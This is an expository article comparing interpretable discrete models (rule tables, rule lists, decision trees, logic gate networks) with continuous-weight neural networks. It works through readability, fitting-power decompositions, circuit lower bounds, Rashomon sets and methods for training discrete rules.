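# Discrete rule tables or continuous weights: whether readable parameters are worth the loss in fitting power

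## Rule tables, continuous weights and what is traded

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a patient's test results, into an output, such as a risk score. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the stored values that determine what it computes, until its outputs match a set of examples. In a neural network these parameters are continuous weights, which are real numbers that each scale a signal passing from one unit to another. Other models have discrete parameters, each of which takes one of a few values, such as the 0 or 1 in one entry of a truth table. People often prefer these models because they can read them. Researchers have argued for years over whether this readability reduces accuracy, and by how much.

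The choice between readability and accuracy matters because losing either can hurt people. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) recounts the case of a model for predicting death from pneumonia that assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthmatics in the data did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have cut back the care that kept them alive. Someone who can read such a rule can remove it before anyone uses the model. But a readable model that is wrong more often also does harm, and Lipton warns that building doctors' trust with transparent models might conflict with the longer-term goal of better health care.

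### One rule, written several ways

Take three inputs, a, b and c, each either off (0) or on (1), and a model whose output is on when at least two of them are on. That sentence describes the model completely. A rule table, also called a truth table or lookup table, gives the output for every combination of the inputs:

| a | b | c | output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
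| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To use the table, a person or a machine finds the row that matches the input and copies its last entry. The last entries of the eight rows are the discrete parameters. Each is 0 or 1, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tables for three inputs, and training means picking one of them.

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first matching rule decides. The example can be written as "if a and b are on, output 1; else if a and c are on, output 1; else if b and c are on, output 1; else output 0." *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a real rule list that the CORELS algorithm learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. The complete model has three rules, which predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20,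 for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

A decision tree tests one input at a time and branches on the result until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. A tree for the example can start by testing a. If a is on, the tree tests b and outputs 1 if b is on. If a is off, it also tests b, but outputs 0 if b is off. In the remaining cases, it tests c and outputs 1 if c is on and 0 if c is off. The tree has five tests and six leaves, and reaching any leaf takes at most three tests.

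A logic gate network passes its input through layers of small units, called gates, until the last ones deliver the output. Each gate takes two values, 0 or 1, and applies one of the 16 possible functions from two bits to one, such as AND, OR or XOR (on when exactly one of the two is on). Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, wire the gates together at random, leave the wiring alone, and learn only which function each gate applies, a choice that takes 4 bits to record. The example needs four gates:

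(a AND b) OR (c AND (a OR b))

This expression is true when a and b are both on, or when c is on together with at least one of them. Each gate is a four-row truth table, so a logic gate network is many tiny rule tables feeding one another. Rules and circuits are hard to separate in any case. The formula (a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c) has the same table. *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2026) points out that such an OR of ANDs is both a set of rules, any one of which is enough for a positive answer, and a two-layer network of AND gates leading into one OR.

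A single neuron can represent the same rule with continuous weights. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. (Most neurons in practice give a graded output instead of 0 or 1.) Suppose the weights for a, b and c are 0.93, 1.08 and 1.01, and the threshold is 1.7. One input alone contributes at most 1.08, so the output stays at 0. The weakest pair, a and c, adds up to 1.94, and all three add up to 3.02, so any two or more inputs give an output of 1, which matches every row of the table.

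Infinitely many other neurons also match the table exactly. A neuron matches whenever no single weight exceeds the threshold but every pair of weights adds up to more than it. With the threshold at 1.7, any three weights strictly between 0.85 and 1.7 work, and multiplying the weights and the threshold by the same positive constant changes nothing. Weights of 0.5, 1.3 and 1.3 also work, but a reader who compared them would conclude that a matters less than b or c, although the three inputs are interchangeable in the table. More than one circuit produces the table too, since swapping the letters in the four-gate formula gives another. But for a given number of gates there are only finitely many such circuits, and each consists of named operations.

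### Four things "readable" can mean

Readability here means how much a person can tell about what a model computes by looking only at its parameters. This covers several abilities, and a model can allow some of them but not others.

One is reading a single parameter. The sixth entry of the table means "when a and c are on and b is off, output 1", whatever the other seven entries are. The weight 0.93 has no such meaning of its own, because its effect depends on the other weights and the threshold. Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Continuous weights vary in how well they meet this standard. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted single weights from small language models, had a larger model write a short description of the contexts in which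 each deletion mattered, and tested the descriptions on fresh text. The descriptions held up robustly for 15% and 9.6% of the sampled nonzero weights in two models whose weights are mostly zero, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Discrete parameters also vary. An AND gate in the sixth layer of a large network is simple, but its inputs are the outputs of earlier gates that have no names.

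Another ability is simulating the whole model by hand, which Lipton calls simulatability. The test is whether a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton separates the model's total size from the length of the computation for one prediction, because a tree can be very large while the path from its root to any leaf stays short. *Position* (2026), which tries to define interpretability through symmetries, adopts a similar test that a user should be able to predict the model's outputs correctly by simulating how it decides. The three-input neuron is readable by this standard, since it takes three multiplications, a sum and a comparison. Lipton concludes that unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

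Neither ability lets a reader work out what the symbols stand for. If a, b and c are fever, cough and low blood oxygen, the table is a triage rule. If they are three altimeters, the same eight rows are a majority vote among instruments. As John Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the difference lies in the labels, which are not part of what the model computes. Lipton's decomposability already requires inputs that a person can interpret individually, which rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered features.

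Formal verification means proving by computer that a model has a stated property on every input in a given set. One such property is that switching an input on never turns the output off. To prove this for the table, a checker compares 12 pairs of rows, because each of the three inputs can be switched on under four settings of the other two. The circuit has the property because AND and OR both have it and chaining gates preserves it. The neuron has it because all three weights are positive. At this size the continuous form has the shortest proof, but the signs of the weights prove much less once thousands of neurons feed one another with both positive and negative weights.

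Lipton's remaining kind of transparency, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which adds up its weighted inputs, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but deep learning offers no comparable guarantee. Such a guarantee is separate from whether anyone can read the trained model. Lipton's list does not include proofs about a finished model.

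### Three parts of fitting power

Fitting power is how well a kind of model can match data. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, review a standard way of taking it apart. Call the excess error the amount by which a trained model's expected error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. Then

excess error ≤ approximation error + optimisation error + 2 × statistical error

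Approximation error is the gap between the best possible predictor and the best model of the given kind. It measures expressiveness, or which functions a kind of model can represent at a given size. Optimisation error measures trainability. It is the gap, on the training data, between the model the training algorithm found and the best-fitting one it could have found. Statistical error, which concerns generalisation, is the largest difference, across all models of that kind, between error on the training sample and error on the population the sample came from. Jiao and colleagues write about neural networks, but the inequality also holds for rule tables because it does not depend on how a model stores its parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats the three as separate bodies of theory, each with its own assumptions. A theorem that rule tables can represent some function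 therefore does not show that anyone can train one to do so.

In the three-input example, the table is more expressive than a single neuron. It can represent any of the 256 functions, and for this reason *TT-Sparse* (2026), which builds rule models out of truth tables, calls a truth-table node the discrete counterpart of a neural network's node. No choice of weights and threshold makes a single neuron output 1 exactly when an odd number of inputs is on.

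A neuron is easier to train than a rule table. Gradient descent, the usual training method, nudges every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Moving a weight from 0.93 to 0.94 shifts the sum by 0.01, and if the output is graded, the error shifts slightly too, so the method has a slope to follow. A table entry can only flip or stay the same, so it provides no such slope. Petersen and colleagues solve this with a relaxation, which replaces the discrete choice with a smooth mixture during training. Each unit computes a weighted average of all 16 gates, with AND turned into the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. After training, each unit keeps only its most probable gate, and the accuracy lost in this step is called the discretisation gap. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) criticises the procedure for choosing gates by their learned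 probabilities rather than by their effect on the task error.

To compare how the two generalise, suppose the training data contain six of the eight rows and omit two, all inputs off and all inputs on. The table can then be completed in four ways, and the data give no reason to prefer any of them. A neuron that fits the six rows must output 0 when all inputs are off and 1 when all are on, because each weight is at most the threshold and each pair of weights sums to more than the threshold, which makes the threshold positive. The neuron can fill in the missing rows only because it cannot represent every function. Its outputs are correct if the true rule is "at least two", but if the rule were "exactly two", it would be wrong when all inputs are on, and no choice of weights and threshold would fit all eight rows.

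### Discreteness, sparsity and size

Rule lists in papers tend to have few values per parameter (discreteness), few inputs per rule (sparsity) and few rules (small size), so it is easy to credit their readability to the wrong property. In a network, sparsity means that each unit has few connections, or equivalently that few weights are nonzero, and size is the total number of parameters.

Making weights discrete does little by itself to make them readable. Computers store even "continuous" weights at finite precision, and lately that precision has become very coarse. In the MXFP4 format, which Kang, Ahn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Integer-Exact Microscaling*, each weight is one of 15 values between −6 and 6, multiplied by a power of two shared across its block of 32 weights. The Chinese company Moonshot uses this format for Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters according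 to its product site (Kimi, 2026). *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey, 2026) examines 29 models with even coarser weights, each of which is −1, 0 or +1. Such a weight has fewer options than a logic gate, but a reader learns no more from one −1 among millions of weights than from 0.93. Rounding does help with the three-input neuron, because it has only three weights. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 with a threshold of 1.5 amount to counting the inputs that are on.

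Even coarse weights scale signals that a unit then adds up, whereas an entry in a rule table is itself an output. Petersen and colleagues make this distinction between their logic gate networks, which have no weights, and binary neural networks, which round weights or signals to two values to approximate an ordinary network more efficiently.

Sparsity can make continuous weights easier to read without making them discrete. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, so that in the sparsest of them only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The nonzero weights were still ordinary real numbers. For simple tasks such as closing a quotation mark correctly, the part of the network responsible was roughly 16 times smaller than in a dense model with the same training loss.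 The ternary models are far less sparse, with zeros making up at most 51.5% of their weights, according to Georganas and colleagues. "Sparse" can also describe models that activate only some of their sub-networks, or experts, at a time. Kimi K3 activates 16 of its 896 experts at a time, but models of that design generally have almost no zero weights.

Logic gate networks and rule tables can both become too large to read. Petersen and colleagues trained logic gate networks with up to 5 million parameters, which are too large to trace by hand even though each gate has only two inputs. A full rule table for 30 inputs has more than a billion rows.

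| Model | Few values per parameter | Few connections per unit | Small enough to read whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORELS rule list in Rudin | yes | yes | yes |
| Three-input neuron with weights 0.93, 1.08, 1.01 | no | no | yes |
| Largest logic gate networks of Petersen and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| Weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues | no | yes | no |
| Ternary language models in Georganas and colleagues | yes | no | no |

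### The answers on offer

People who disagree about how much fitting power is lost for readability often have different problems in mind. Some hold that there is usually no loss. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth for structured data with meaningful features, and *NeuroRule* (2026) reports evolved rule sets whose results challenge it. Others think the loss is real but would accept it where the stakes are high. In support of a real loss, *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) observes that the extensions that greatly improve decision trees also make them harder to interpret, and that trees still do not outperform neural networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features. A third view is that the gain in readability vanishes at scale. One reply to Wentworth's essay is that a model with 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to interpret than one with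 5,000, but the difference between a trillion and a quadrillion hardly matters because nobody can interpret either. Sparse networks have so far run into difficulty at a much smaller size, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, puts at tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

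## Mathematical results on what rule tables can express

A full rule table can represent every function of its inputs, but its drawback is its length. A table for k inputs, each on or off, has 2^k rows, which allows 2^(2^k) different tables. Ten inputs give 1,024 rows and about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ tables. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) uses this count to illustrate how many different models can fit the same data. Twenty inputs give 1,048,576 rows. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 factors, according to Rudin. If each were a yes-or-no question, the full table would have over 10³⁹ rows.

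Long tables also need a lot of data, because examples settle only the rows they cover, as in the three-input table with two rows missing. If the examples cover 100,000 of the 1,048,576 rows for 20 inputs, 2^948,576 tables still agree with all of them. Learning theory describes this freedom as shattering. A class of models shatters a set of inputs if, for every possible labelling of the set, some model in the class reproduces that labelling. The VC dimension of a class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, point out that an algorithm that only looks for the best fit cannot be expected to learn from data that its class shatters.

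The class of all tables on 20 inputs shatters every set of rows, so its VC dimension is the number of rows, 1,048,576. A single threshold neuron on the same inputs has a VC dimension of 21. The neuron uses the same 20 weights for every row, so a training example that changes one input's weight changes the sum in half of the rows, including rows that the data never covered.

A small table avoids the problem by ignoring inputs. A table on 3 of the 20 inputs has 8 entries, and each entry sets the output for 131,072 rows of the full table. Its predictions carry over to new cases if the other 17 inputs do not affect the output.

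### Flat rules and layered circuits

People usually write rules as an OR of ANDs, where each AND is called a term. A term that mentions only some of the inputs covers many rows, so a few terms can sometimes replace a long table.

They cannot do so for parity, the function that is on when an odd number of inputs is on. If a term leaves out an input, flipping that input changes the parity but not the term, so a term that is true for some setting must also be true for one where the output should be 0. Every term must therefore include every input, which makes it true for exactly one setting. With 20 inputs, 524,288 settings have an odd number on, and each needs its own term. *CNF Encodings of Parity* (2022) uses the same flip to prove the corresponding result for an AND of ORs. But a chain of 19 XOR gates can compute the parity of 20 inputs by combining the first two inputs, then the result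 with the third, and so on.

The majority function of 21 inputs is on when at least 11 inputs are on. *Computing Majority by Constant Depth Majority Circuits with Low Fan-in Gates* (2016) calls the settings with exactly 11 inputs on minterms. In an OR of ANDs that computes majority, a term that is true for a minterm must require all 11 of that minterm's on inputs, because otherwise the term could stay true with only 10 inputs on. That term is false for every other minterm, so each minterm needs its own term. The smallest OR of ANDs therefore has 352,716 terms, one for each way to choose 11 inputs from 21. A single neuron with every weight equal to 1 and a threshold of 10.5 computes the same function.

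A layered circuit also needs few gates to compute majority. Ordinary adder circuits use 84 two-input gates to count the inputs that are on as a five-digit binary number, and four more gates check whether the count is at least 11. Parity, which one neuron cannot compute, takes 21 neurons in two layers. Twenty of them each detect whether at least k inputs are on, for k from 1 to 20, and the last adds their outputs with alternating weights of +1 and −1.

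| Function | Full table | OR of ANDs | Two-input gates | Threshold neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 20 inputs | 1,048,576 rows | 524,288 terms | 19 | 21 or fewer |
| Majority of 21 inputs | 2,097,152 rows | 352,716 terms | 88 or fewer | 1 |

Parity needs so many terms because an OR of ANDs has only two layers. A third layer greatly reduces the number of gates, even without XOR gates, if AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs. The 20 inputs can be divided into five blocks of four. Each block has 8 OR gates that all output 1 exactly when an odd number of its inputs are on, and another 8 that all output 1 exactly when an even number are on, for 80 OR gates across the five blocks. The total number of inputs that are on is odd in 16 of the 32 combinations of odd and even blocks. One AND gate for each of those 16 combinations and a final OR gate bring the circuit to 97 gates.

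Johan Håstad proved in 1986 a limit on how much each extra layer can reduce the number of gates. With d layers of AND and OR gates, parity of n inputs needs at least 2^(c·n^(1/(d−1))) gates, where c is a constant that *Separating Circuits* (2021) puts at 1/10. The exponent grows in proportion to n for two layers, to the square root of n for three, and to the cube root for four. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (Wesonga, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a bound with the same growth. For majority, the same question stayed open for decades because the best known circuits were larger than those for parity. *Optimal Shallow Circuits for Majority* (Lecomte and Ramakrishnan, 2026) settles it with a construction found by the AI model GPT-6 Astra. The construction splits the inputs into blocks, compares the counts in pairs of blocks, and ORs together enough of these tests to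 cover every input setting that should give a 1. Up to a constant factor in the exponent, majority needs no more gates than parity at any fixed depth, and neither does any other function that depends only on how many inputs are on.

Allowing some errors shortens flat rules, but the number of terms can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For parity on 20 inputs, the rule "an odd number of the first ten inputs is on, or an odd number of the last ten is" takes 1,024 terms instead of the 524,288 needed for an exact rule. It is wrong whenever both halves are odd, which happens in a quarter of all settings. *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form* (2020) generalizes this to n inputs, with 2^((1−2ε)n) terms for an error rate of ε. It also cites a theorem of Boppana and Håstad that an OR of ANDs with at most 1% error on parity needs at least 2^(n/16) terms.

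Even with layers, most functions need large circuits. A circuit of s two-input gates on 20 inputs can be written in at most s × (4 + 2 log₂(s + 20)) bits, since each gate needs 4 bits for its type and two addresses for its inputs. For 30,000 gates this is about 1.01 million bits, fewer than the 1,048,576 bits in the full table, so circuits of this size can compute only a tiny fraction of all functions. Similarly, a neural network of fixed shape with 60,000 16-bit weights has at most 2^960,000 settings, while there are 2^1,048,576 functions. Neither kind of model can represent most functions at a manageable size, so both depend on the useful functions being among the exceptions.

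### Networks as circuits and as trees

Computers run neural networks as Boolean circuits. A processor stores each weight and signal as a string of bits, and its adders and multipliers consist of logic gates. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes about 320 two-input gates in a standard layout. Replacing every operation in a network with its gates gives a circuit with the same outputs, rounding included. Conversely, a neuron with weights of 1 and 1 acts as an AND gate if its threshold is 1.5 and as an OR gate if its threshold is 0.5. At a fixed precision, a network can be converted to a circuit, or a circuit to a network, with only a proportional increase in size.

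Making parameters discrete therefore does not by itself reduce what a model can express. The loss comes from keeping the model small or flat enough to read. For example, a network that uses each of a million 8-bit weights once would become a circuit of more than 300 million gates. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes logic networks as limited by their discrete operators and sparse two-input wiring. The wiring sets a hard limit when the number of layers is fixed. After four layers of two-input gates, an output can depend on at most 16 inputs, and adding layers raises that number.

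Networks also convert exactly into decision trees, though far less economically. The conversion works for networks of ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum plus a constant, pass it on if it is positive, and output 0 otherwise. Take two inputs x and y and three such units:

h₁ = ReLU(x − y)

h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1)

output = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

The tree first tests whether x − y is positive, and then whether x + y − 1 is. On each branch, h₁ − h₂ is linear. If both are positive, it equals 1 − 2y, so the tree tests whether y is below 0.5 and outputs 1 − 2y if it is and 0 if not. If only x − y is positive, the tree outputs x − y without another test, because the first test has already shown that it is positive. On the other two branches the output is 0. This tree has five leaves and matches the network everywhere. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision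 Trees* (2023) gives an algorithm of this kind for networks that control machines, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that an exact tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network.

Each unit can double the number of leaves. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, show that M units can represent a tree with 2^M leaves, which is 1,048,576 for 20 units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. No input can reach some of the branches, as in the example, and when there are few input variables, most branches are unreachable. Twenty units in one layer can divide a plane into at most 211 regions, so the conversion may be practical for a small controller with two sensors but not for an image classifier. Even a small tree of this kind is hard to read, because each branch compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold and so still contains continuous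 weights.

Trees also become large when a function applies one rule many times. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) considers programs that repeatedly apply a simple tree to the nodes of a graph. Some of these functions take polynomial time to evaluate, but no polynomial-size decision tree can represent them. A flat tree has to represent each application separately, whereas a graph neural network reuses one set of parameters at every node.

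### Approximation error against estimation error

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) holds that requiring models to be interpretable fundamentally limits their expressivity. In one sense this is true by definition. Dziugaite and colleagues treat requiring readability as restricting a class of models to the subset that somebody judges interpretable. The best model in the subset can't fit better than the best model in the whole class, so approximation error rises or stays the same.

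A smaller class also leaves less room for overfitting, however. Estimation error is the gap in true error between the model that training picks and the best one in the class. If training finds the best fit to m examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ this gap is at most of the order of

√((VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / m)

and a subset never has a larger VC dimension than the whole class. The net cost of readability is the rise in approximation error minus the fall in estimation error, which can be positive, zero or negative.

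All three can happen with the same models. Suppose ten binary inputs take each of their 1,024 combinations equally often, and the label copies input a but is flipped at random 20% of the time. One learner gets 1,024 examples and fills in a full table by majority vote, guessing in rows that have no examples. About 37% of the rows have none and most of the others have one or two, so the table is wrong on about 38% of new cases. A second learner can only output one of the inputs or its opposite. It has 20 rules to choose from, almost certainly finds the right one, and is wrong 20% of the time, the lowest error rate possible.

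If the label instead follows a XOR b, with the same noise, the table is still wrong 38% of the time, but every single-input rule is wrong half the time. If the label copies a again but there are 100,000 examples, the table's error falls to about 20%, the same as the single-input learner's.

Dziugaite and colleagues also argue that when a large class can reach almost zero error, its estimation error may shrink in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m, which can outweigh the smaller class's advantage. Their analysis mostly assumes that training finds the best-fitting model, although finding the best readable rule can be computationally much harder than fitting a less readable one.

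### The Rashomon argument

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) observes that accuracy and interpretability conflict only when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that this set is often large enough to make an interpretable member likely. They call it the Rashomon set, a name that goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman and to Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. For a class of models F and a tolerance θ,

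Rashomon set = all f in F with training error(f) ≤ lowest training error in F + θ

The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the class that belongs to this set.

Semenova and colleagues' simplest theorem treats the readable models as a random sample from a larger class, and calls a model good if its true error is close to the lowest in that class. If the larger class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good, a sample of 526 is enough to ensure, with probability at least 99%, that the lowest training error in the sample is close to the lowest true error in the whole class. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must contain 5,156 models. They call this set-up artificial because nobody picks readable models at random, and they note that nobody can check the true errors.

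A second theorem replaces random sampling with two conditions. The loss must change smoothly as the model changes, and every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model within a distance δ of it. The Rashomon set then contains at least as many simple models as the number of non-overlapping balls of radius δ that fit inside it. The second condition nearly assumes the conclusion, and it fails for some functions. For the parity of 20 inputs, a tree that tests fewer than 20 inputs on each path is wrong on exactly half of all settings, because every leaf covers as many odd settings as even ones, so no such tree is close to an accurate model.

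The ratio can be small even when the number of good models is huge. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the Rashomon set grows like B^N for N data records, where B depends on the tolerance and is at most 2. Its models are patterns of yes-or-no decisions on those records, so there are 2^N in all. If B were 1.9 and N were 1,000, there would be more than 10²⁷⁸ good patterns, but they would make up fewer than one in 10²² of all patterns.

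Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain large ratios by noise in the labels. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases and chance flips 20% of the labels, the model appears wrong on 26%, and the variance of its error on a single case rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. Training error then becomes a less reliable guide to error on new cases. An analyst who holds back some data for checking will notice this and move to a smaller class of models, such as shallower trees. The paper proves that good models make up a larger fraction of smaller classes for decision trees under certain assumptions, and observes the same pattern on 19 datasets. It also reports that published estimates of label noise in real datasets range from 8% to 38.5%.

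Breiman argued in 2001 that accurate models generally have to be complex. Rudin (2025) replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the conflict between accuracy and simplicity disappears when outcomes are noisy enough and simple models can approximate complex ones. Rudin excludes vision and language, where complex networks dominate. Those problems are not noisy in the relevant sense, because a picture determines whether it contains a chair. Rudin's "simple" models also include generalised additive models, which add up one curve per input, so the argument supports small models in general, not discrete rules in particular. Part of the advantage that noise gives to small model classes comes from estimation error, so that advantage shrinks as data accumulate.

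A large Rashomon set also has a drawback for readers, because training returns one of many rule lists that fit about equally well, and slightly different data could have produced another. According to *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated*, a model chosen when the ratio is large reflects random variation in the data, not a stable signal. Even a reader who understands exactly what such a model computes can be wrong to treat its rules as facts about patients or defendants.

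### When a small tree can approximate a concept

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask how deep a tree built from a given collection of simple tests must be to imitate a given yes-or-no function, such as a trained network. Their question does not involve training data. The function is approximable if, for every distribution of inputs and every error rate ε above zero, some finite tree disagrees with it at most a fraction ε of the time. It is interpretable if the tree's depth also has a limit that depends on ε but not on the distribution, at least when ε is small enough.

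For tests of finite VC dimension, they prove that there are exactly three possibilities: the function is not approximable, it is approximable but no such limit on the depth exists, or one fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every ε. So if a limit exists, it never has to grow as ε shrinks.

The inside of a circle illustrates all three. If the tests can only compare the horizontal coordinate with a number, no tree can separate two points that lie one directly above the other. If the tests can use any straight line, a tree can approximate the circle as closely as desired under any one distribution of the data, but the depth it needs grows without limit as the data concentrate near the edge. If no data fall within a fixed margin outside the edge, a polygon fits in the gap, so a fixed number of lines separates inside from outside perfectly.

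The proof of the fixed depth resembles boosting, a method that combines many weak models into a strong one. Suppose trees of some depth d can beat a coin flip by a fixed margin under every distribution. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that, for any finite set of points, a weighted majority vote of these trees can classify every point correctly. A sample of r trees, drawn according to the weights, reproduces that majority vote, and r does not depend on ε. Attaching copies of each sampled tree to the leaves of the previous one gives a single tree of depth r × d. If no depth achieves the margin under every distribution, Bressan and colleagues combine the hard distributions into one for which no fixed depth is enough.

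The result also holds for other measures of complexity, including circuit size. But a tree of the fixed depth may be far too large to read, and the theorem is trivial for a fixed number of binary inputs, because a tree can test them all. With 20 inputs, for example, such a tree computes their parity exactly, so parity counts as interpretable at depth 20, although the tree has 1,048,576 leaves. Bressan and colleagues do not address how much data or computation it would take to find a suitable tree.

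*Interpretable DNFs* (2025) measures how much a person has to read by certificate complexity instead of tree depth. Certificate complexity is the smallest k for which both the function and its opposite are ORs of ANDs with at most k inputs per term, so every answer has a reason that mentions at most k inputs. A tree of depth k guarantees such reasons, but some functions with short reasons have no equally shallow tree. For example, two inputs with the same value settle the rule "at least two of three inputs are on", yet any tree for it must sometimes test all three. For majority of 21 inputs, 11 inputs are always enough to justify the answer, although a tree may have to test all 21. For parity of 20 inputs, every reason has to mention all 20.

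## Experiments on training discrete rules

A circuit of logic gates can compute anything that a neural network can, and its size grows only in proportion to the network's. But gradient descent cannot find the right gates directly, because the choice of gate is discrete, like an entry in a rule table, and so has no slope to follow. For a circuit of four gates, a computer can try all 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations. But Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Mind the Gap* that a network with six layers of 64,000 gates each, a typical size for recognising handwritten digits, has about 10^462,382 combinations.

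Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that building the decision tree that needs the fewest tests on average is also NP-hard. A method that always did this quickly would make it possible to solve thousands of other problems quickly, such as scheduling, for which no fast method is known. The proof concerns the worst case, so a good tree for a particular dataset may still be easy to find.

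### Search without gradients

Most software grows decision trees greedily. It tries every available test on the training examples, keeps the one that separates the labels best, and repeats this within each branch until no test helps, without revisiting earlier choices. Suppose the label is a XOR b, and a third input c is a noisy copy of the label that is right 60% of the time. Knowing only a or only b does not help predict the label, so the software tests c first. Within each branch, a and b are still useless on their own, so growth stops with a tree that is wrong 40% of the time, even though a tree that tests a and then b would classify every example correctly.

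Branch-and-bound search avoids such mistakes and proves that its answer is the best one. CORELS, which learned the three-rule list for Broward County, uses this method. It builds lists one rule at a time and scores them by their error rate plus a fixed penalty for each rule. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 and the best complete list so far has three rules and misclassifies 200 of 1,000 people, for a score of 0.23. If another list starts with two rules that already misclassify 215 people, later rules cannot correct those errors, because the first matching rule determines each person's prediction. Every list with this start therefore scores at least 0.235, so the search discards them all. In favourable cases it skips nearly all lists, but in the worst case the number it has to check still grows exponentially.

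Mutation and selection can train a model without slopes or bounds. A program copies the model, changes a rule or gate at random, and keeps the copy if it makes fewer errors. Petersen and colleagues write that this works for small models but becomes infeasible for larger ones. A network with 384,000 gates allows 5.76 million single-gate changes, and testing each one requires running the data through the network again. Gradient descent, by contrast, gets a slope for every parameter from a single backward pass. Petersen and colleagues cite an evolved network that reached 94.2% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with only 1,849 connections, although its units computed continuous functions such as sines.

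Satrajit Chatterjee's method fills in a network of lookup tables by counting. Each table entry records which label was more common among the training examples that reached it. The method needs no search, but it was only 90% accurate at telling the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9.

### Relaxation, one gate at a time

Petersen and colleagues made networks with millions of gates trainable by making the choice of gate continuous. They first turn the input into bits, for example by checking whether each pixel is brighter than some threshold. The gates are wired together at random, and the wiring stays fixed. During training, signals can take any value from 0 to 1, and a smooth formula replaces each of the 16 possible two-input gates. The formula treats the two incoming signals as the probabilities that two independent bits are 1, and gives the probability that the gate would output 1.

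| Gate | Smooth formula | Output for a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| a AND b | ab | 0.18 |
| a OR b | a + b − ab | 0.92 |
| a XOR b | a + b − 2ab | 0.74 |
| NOT (a AND b) | 1 − ab | 0.82 |
| a (passes a on) | a | 0.90 |

When a and b are exactly 0 or 1, each formula agrees with its gate's truth table.

To make the choice itself smooth, every unit stores 16 real-valued scores w₀ to w₁₅ and converts them to probabilities with the softmax function:

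pᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / (exp(w₀) + … + exp(w₁₅))

The unit outputs the average of the 16 formulas, weighted by these probabilities. Each class has its own group of output gates. With 1,000 output gates and ten digits, for example, each digit gets 100, and the network predicts the digit whose gates have the highest total. Every step is differentiable, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust the scores. After training, each unit keeps only its most probable gate.

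*Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this last step goes wrong. Suppose the correct function is OR, but a unit assigns a probability of 0.4 to passing on *a*, 0.3 to passing on *b* and 0.3 to OR.

| a | b | Weighted average | Most probable gate (a) | Correct output (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
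| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

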